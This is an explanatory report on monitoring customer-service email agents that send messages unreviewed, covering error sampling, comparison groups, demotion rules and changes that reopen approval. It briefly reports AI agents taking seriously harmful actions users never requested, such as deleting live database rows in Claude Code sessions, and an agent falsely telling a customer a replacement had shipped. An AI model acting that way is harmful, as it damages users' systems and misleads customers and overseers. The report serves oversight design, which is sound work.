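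Four weeks is a long time for a fault to go unnoticed. At 10,000 messages a month, or about 2,300 a week, an agent with a 3% error rate sends about 70 faulty messages every week. A second limit of six errors among the 100 messages checked in a week would have a 94% chance of catching a sudden jump to a 10% error rate that same week, and would rarely be triggered by chance.

Random samples will usually miss rare, severe errors, just as they do before promotion. Langfuse also runs automated checks on every sent reply for behaviour that could damage the firm's reputation. These flag messages after sending so that staff can contact the customer quickly. They probably wouldn't catch an ordinary error such as a wrong delivery date, so the random sample is still needed.

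Graders need to check what happened as well as what the message said. Shekhar, in *Where AI Email Agents Actually Fail*, gives an example from his work at a company that sells such agents. An agent told a customer that a replacement had shipped, because the shipping system had reported success without creating a label. The message passed a quality check as accurate and well-toned, the dashboard counted the case as resolved, and nobody noticed the error for six days. This is one vendor's anecdote, but there is a simple remedy. When a reply depends on an action, the grader should look for evidence of that action, such as a parcel's tracking record.

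### Keeping part of the category under review

A firm can also let the agent send 90% of a category's messages unreviewed and keep a random 10% in the draft queue. At 2,300 messages a week, reviewers would still accept, edit or discard about 230 drafts. If the share accepted without edits falls from 90% to 80% with the same reviewers, the agent or the incoming messages have probably changed. The sample also keeps reviewers in practice in case the whole category has to return to review.

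This group is a useful comparison because the same outside events affect both groups each week. If a courier strike raises repeat contacts equally in both, promotion isn't the cause. Assigning customers rather than single messages to a group keeps a customer's follow-up questions on the same route. With the volumes above, a rise in repeat contacts from 29% to 34% would have an 80% chance of being statistically significant within three to four weeks. Comparing graded errors takes far longer, because an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% error rate from a 2% one requires about 2,300 graded messages in each group.

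The difference between the groups shows only what review was preventing, so the firm still needs the graded sample to know how often the agent is wrong.

T-Tech ran a large experiment of this kind on a different system, which carries out support procedures as well as writing messages. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) compared a version that needed a person to confirm the final step with one that could finish by itself. Each group had about 17,000 customers over seven days. Staff time per customer fell from 188 to 150 seconds, and blind graders found no significant difference in quality.

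That is encouraging, but the graders scored whole chats from 0 to 100, and an average can hide rare but serious failures. If 1% of chats dropped from 100 to 0, the average would fall by one point. That is smaller than the margin of error on the difference between the groups, which would be about 1.6 points with 2,800 graded chats in each group, assuming the spread of scores that T-Tech used to plan its samples.

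Such comparisons are much weaker without random assignment. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) reports that reviewers judged 89.5% of a new customer-service agent's sessions accurate after launch, against 79.0% for an older system, with 1,508 sessions each. Customers reached the two systems through different entry points, so they may have asked different questions. The paper presents the result as descriptive.

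### Anthropic's comparison of real sessions

Anthropic has published a comparison of harm in its coding tool, Claude Code, under human approval and under an automated check. The comparison used sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm, meaning damage on the level of deleting rows from a live database, occurred without an explicit request in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of sessions under the automated check.

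These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions its systems flagged in each mode. If they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automated ones, serious harm would appear in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all automated ones, reversing the ranking. The true flagging rates could equally well widen the gap.

Users had also chosen their mode, since the automated check wasn't yet the default. People who work on live systems may have kept manual approval because their mistakes could do more damage, and their sessions would then have had more chances for serious harm. The data came only from accounts that had agreed to share it, and their users may differ from the rest.

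The result fits with the poor catch rate in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, and is a good reason not to assume that manual approval prevents all harm. But it compares two kinds of check. A firm that stops reviewing a category of messages and adds no other check is closer to the quarter of Claude Code sessions that start with permission prompts switched off, and Anthropic gives no harm rate for those sessions.

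### Does acceptance predict later errors?

No published study or company record appears to compare, category by category, acceptance rates before promotion with graded error rates afterwards. Many firms are therefore relying on a plausible but untested assumption that high acceptance rates predict low error rates once messages go out unreviewed.

The closest record comes from T-Tech, where reviewers in the drafting stage accepted only 50.8% of the messages the system suggested, compared with 86.7% of its clicks. Borovkov and colleagues examined samples from 9,370 rejected suggestions of all kinds and estimated that 37.2% had been acceptable. Some reviewers had only softened the wording or made an optional check first.

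T-Tech then trained a second model to predict which suggestions reviewers would accept, and let the system act only on those with high scores. Since quality didn't measurably fall, predicted acceptance seems to have helped in choosing what to automate. But the paper reports no later error rates by category. It is also inconsistent about whether a person must approve messages. It describes conversations that finish with no human involvement, but its ethics statement says that sending a message requires explicit approval.

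Evidence from software also suggests that acceptance can follow habit more than quality. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined fixes that coding agents proposed for slow programs. The best predictor of whether a project accepted a fix was how it had treated agents' earlier proposals. Tests and speed measurements attached to the fix made no detectable difference. These are correlations, and a project may have good reasons for trusting an agent, but acceptance rates would still partly reflect how the project treats agents, not just the quality of the fixes.

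A proper comparison would need the following for each message category:

- the unedited acceptance rate, with its denominator, for a fixed period before promotion;
- a blind-graded error rate for the original drafts from that period;
- a blind-graded error rate for messages sent after promotion, by the same standard;
- the agent's version and the mix of messages in both periods.

A study of whether acceptance rates predict the quality of unreviewed messages would need categories with low acceptance rates. If a firm lets agents send unreviewed messages only in categories above 95%, the rates barely differ, and the study could miss a real relationship. Ending review in bad categories would be irresponsible, but the firm can grade drafts in the categories it still reviews. One firm may still have too few categories. With ten categories, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be statistically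 significant, while with fifty, 0.28 is enough. Several firms would probably have to pool their results.

### Returning a category to review

Some systems already return to human approval automatically when they reach a set limit. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after its automated check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, according to Anthropic. T-Tech groups conversations by issue and monitors each group separately. If a group crosses a warning limit, the software stops automation for that group only, and reviewers go back to approving actions there. Borovkov and colleagues require retraining, a new confidence threshold and a further period with human confirmation before automation resumes.

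For a category of 2,300 messages a week, a demotion rule could look like this:

| Trigger | Deadline for returning the category to drafts | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| One confirmed critical error | One hour | Any shift leader |
| Six material errors in a week's 100 graded messages | Same day | The software |
| Ten material errors in four weeks' 400 | Next working day | The software |
| No graded sample for a week | Next working day | The software |

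The last trigger prevents a lapse in grading from being mistaken for a run of good results. If repeat contacts rise clearly above the comparison group's level, that should prompt extra grading within a few days, since the rise may have an innocent cause.

Demotion should take less evidence and less seniority than promotion. A shift leader should be able to demote a category without waiting for a monthly meeting, because customers could keep getting wrong messages in the meantime. If the shift leader is wrong, the firm pays for some unnecessary review until someone finds the cause. The person who approved the original promotion should approve any return to automatic sending. At this volume, even a critical error rate of 0.05% means about one critical error a week, so a category that keeps setting off the first trigger shouldn't be promoted at all.

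The rule works only if somebody is available to review. At 90 seconds a draft, 10,000 messages a month take 250 hours to review. If a firm has already reassigned its reviewers, either drafts will pile up or whoever reviews them will approve everything to clear the backlog. Someone also has to find the customers who received the faulty messages. If the cause was an outdated help article, the log should let them list every reply that used it.

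### Changes that reopen the decision

A category can also need a new decision before any error appears, because the evidence behind the old decision no longer applies. In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) have experts grade the answers a system would release, then use an exact statistical test to approve a release rule. This limits the error rate with a stated level of confidence, but only if the system stays fixed after testing and new tasks resemble the old ones. Cho and Sun also prove that giving the system more attempts at an answer can raise or lower the error rate among released answers, so even a small change of settings can matter.

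At least five changes should therefore reopen a promotion:

- **Model:** the firm or its supplier replaces or updates the model behind the agent.
- **Prompt:** someone rewrites the agent's instructions.
- **Policy:** the returns period drops from 30 days to 14, so replies that graders passed last month would now be wrong.
- **Data source:** the agent gains or loses access to order records, or staff reorganise the help articles.
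- **Mix of messages:** a new product, market or season changes what customers ask.

Hsu and colleagues would add three more: the removal of an important safeguard, permission for the agent to take more consequential actions, and a change in who is responsible for it.

The firm controls the first four, so it can return the category to drafts before making the change and grade a new sample. The mix of messages may shift without anyone deciding to change it. Suppose the agent makes errors in 0.5% of simple messages and 6% of complicated ones. If complicated messages grow from 10% to 30% of the category, the overall error rate doubles from about 1% to 2%, although the agent is the same. *CARE* (2026), which describes a system for improving customer-service agents, treats the live rate of bad cases as a monitoring signal for this reason, and compares versions of an agent on a fixed set of cases.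 By running both checks, the firm can tell whether the agent or the traffic has changed. In either case, the category may have to go back to review, since customers are getting twice as many wrong answers.

Firms will miss some of these changes, so a promotion should also have an end date. Hsu and colleagues suggest that approval could lapse automatically after a set number of days unless someone renews it with fresh evidence. Under that rule, a message category would go back to drafts on the end date unless graders had passed a new sample.
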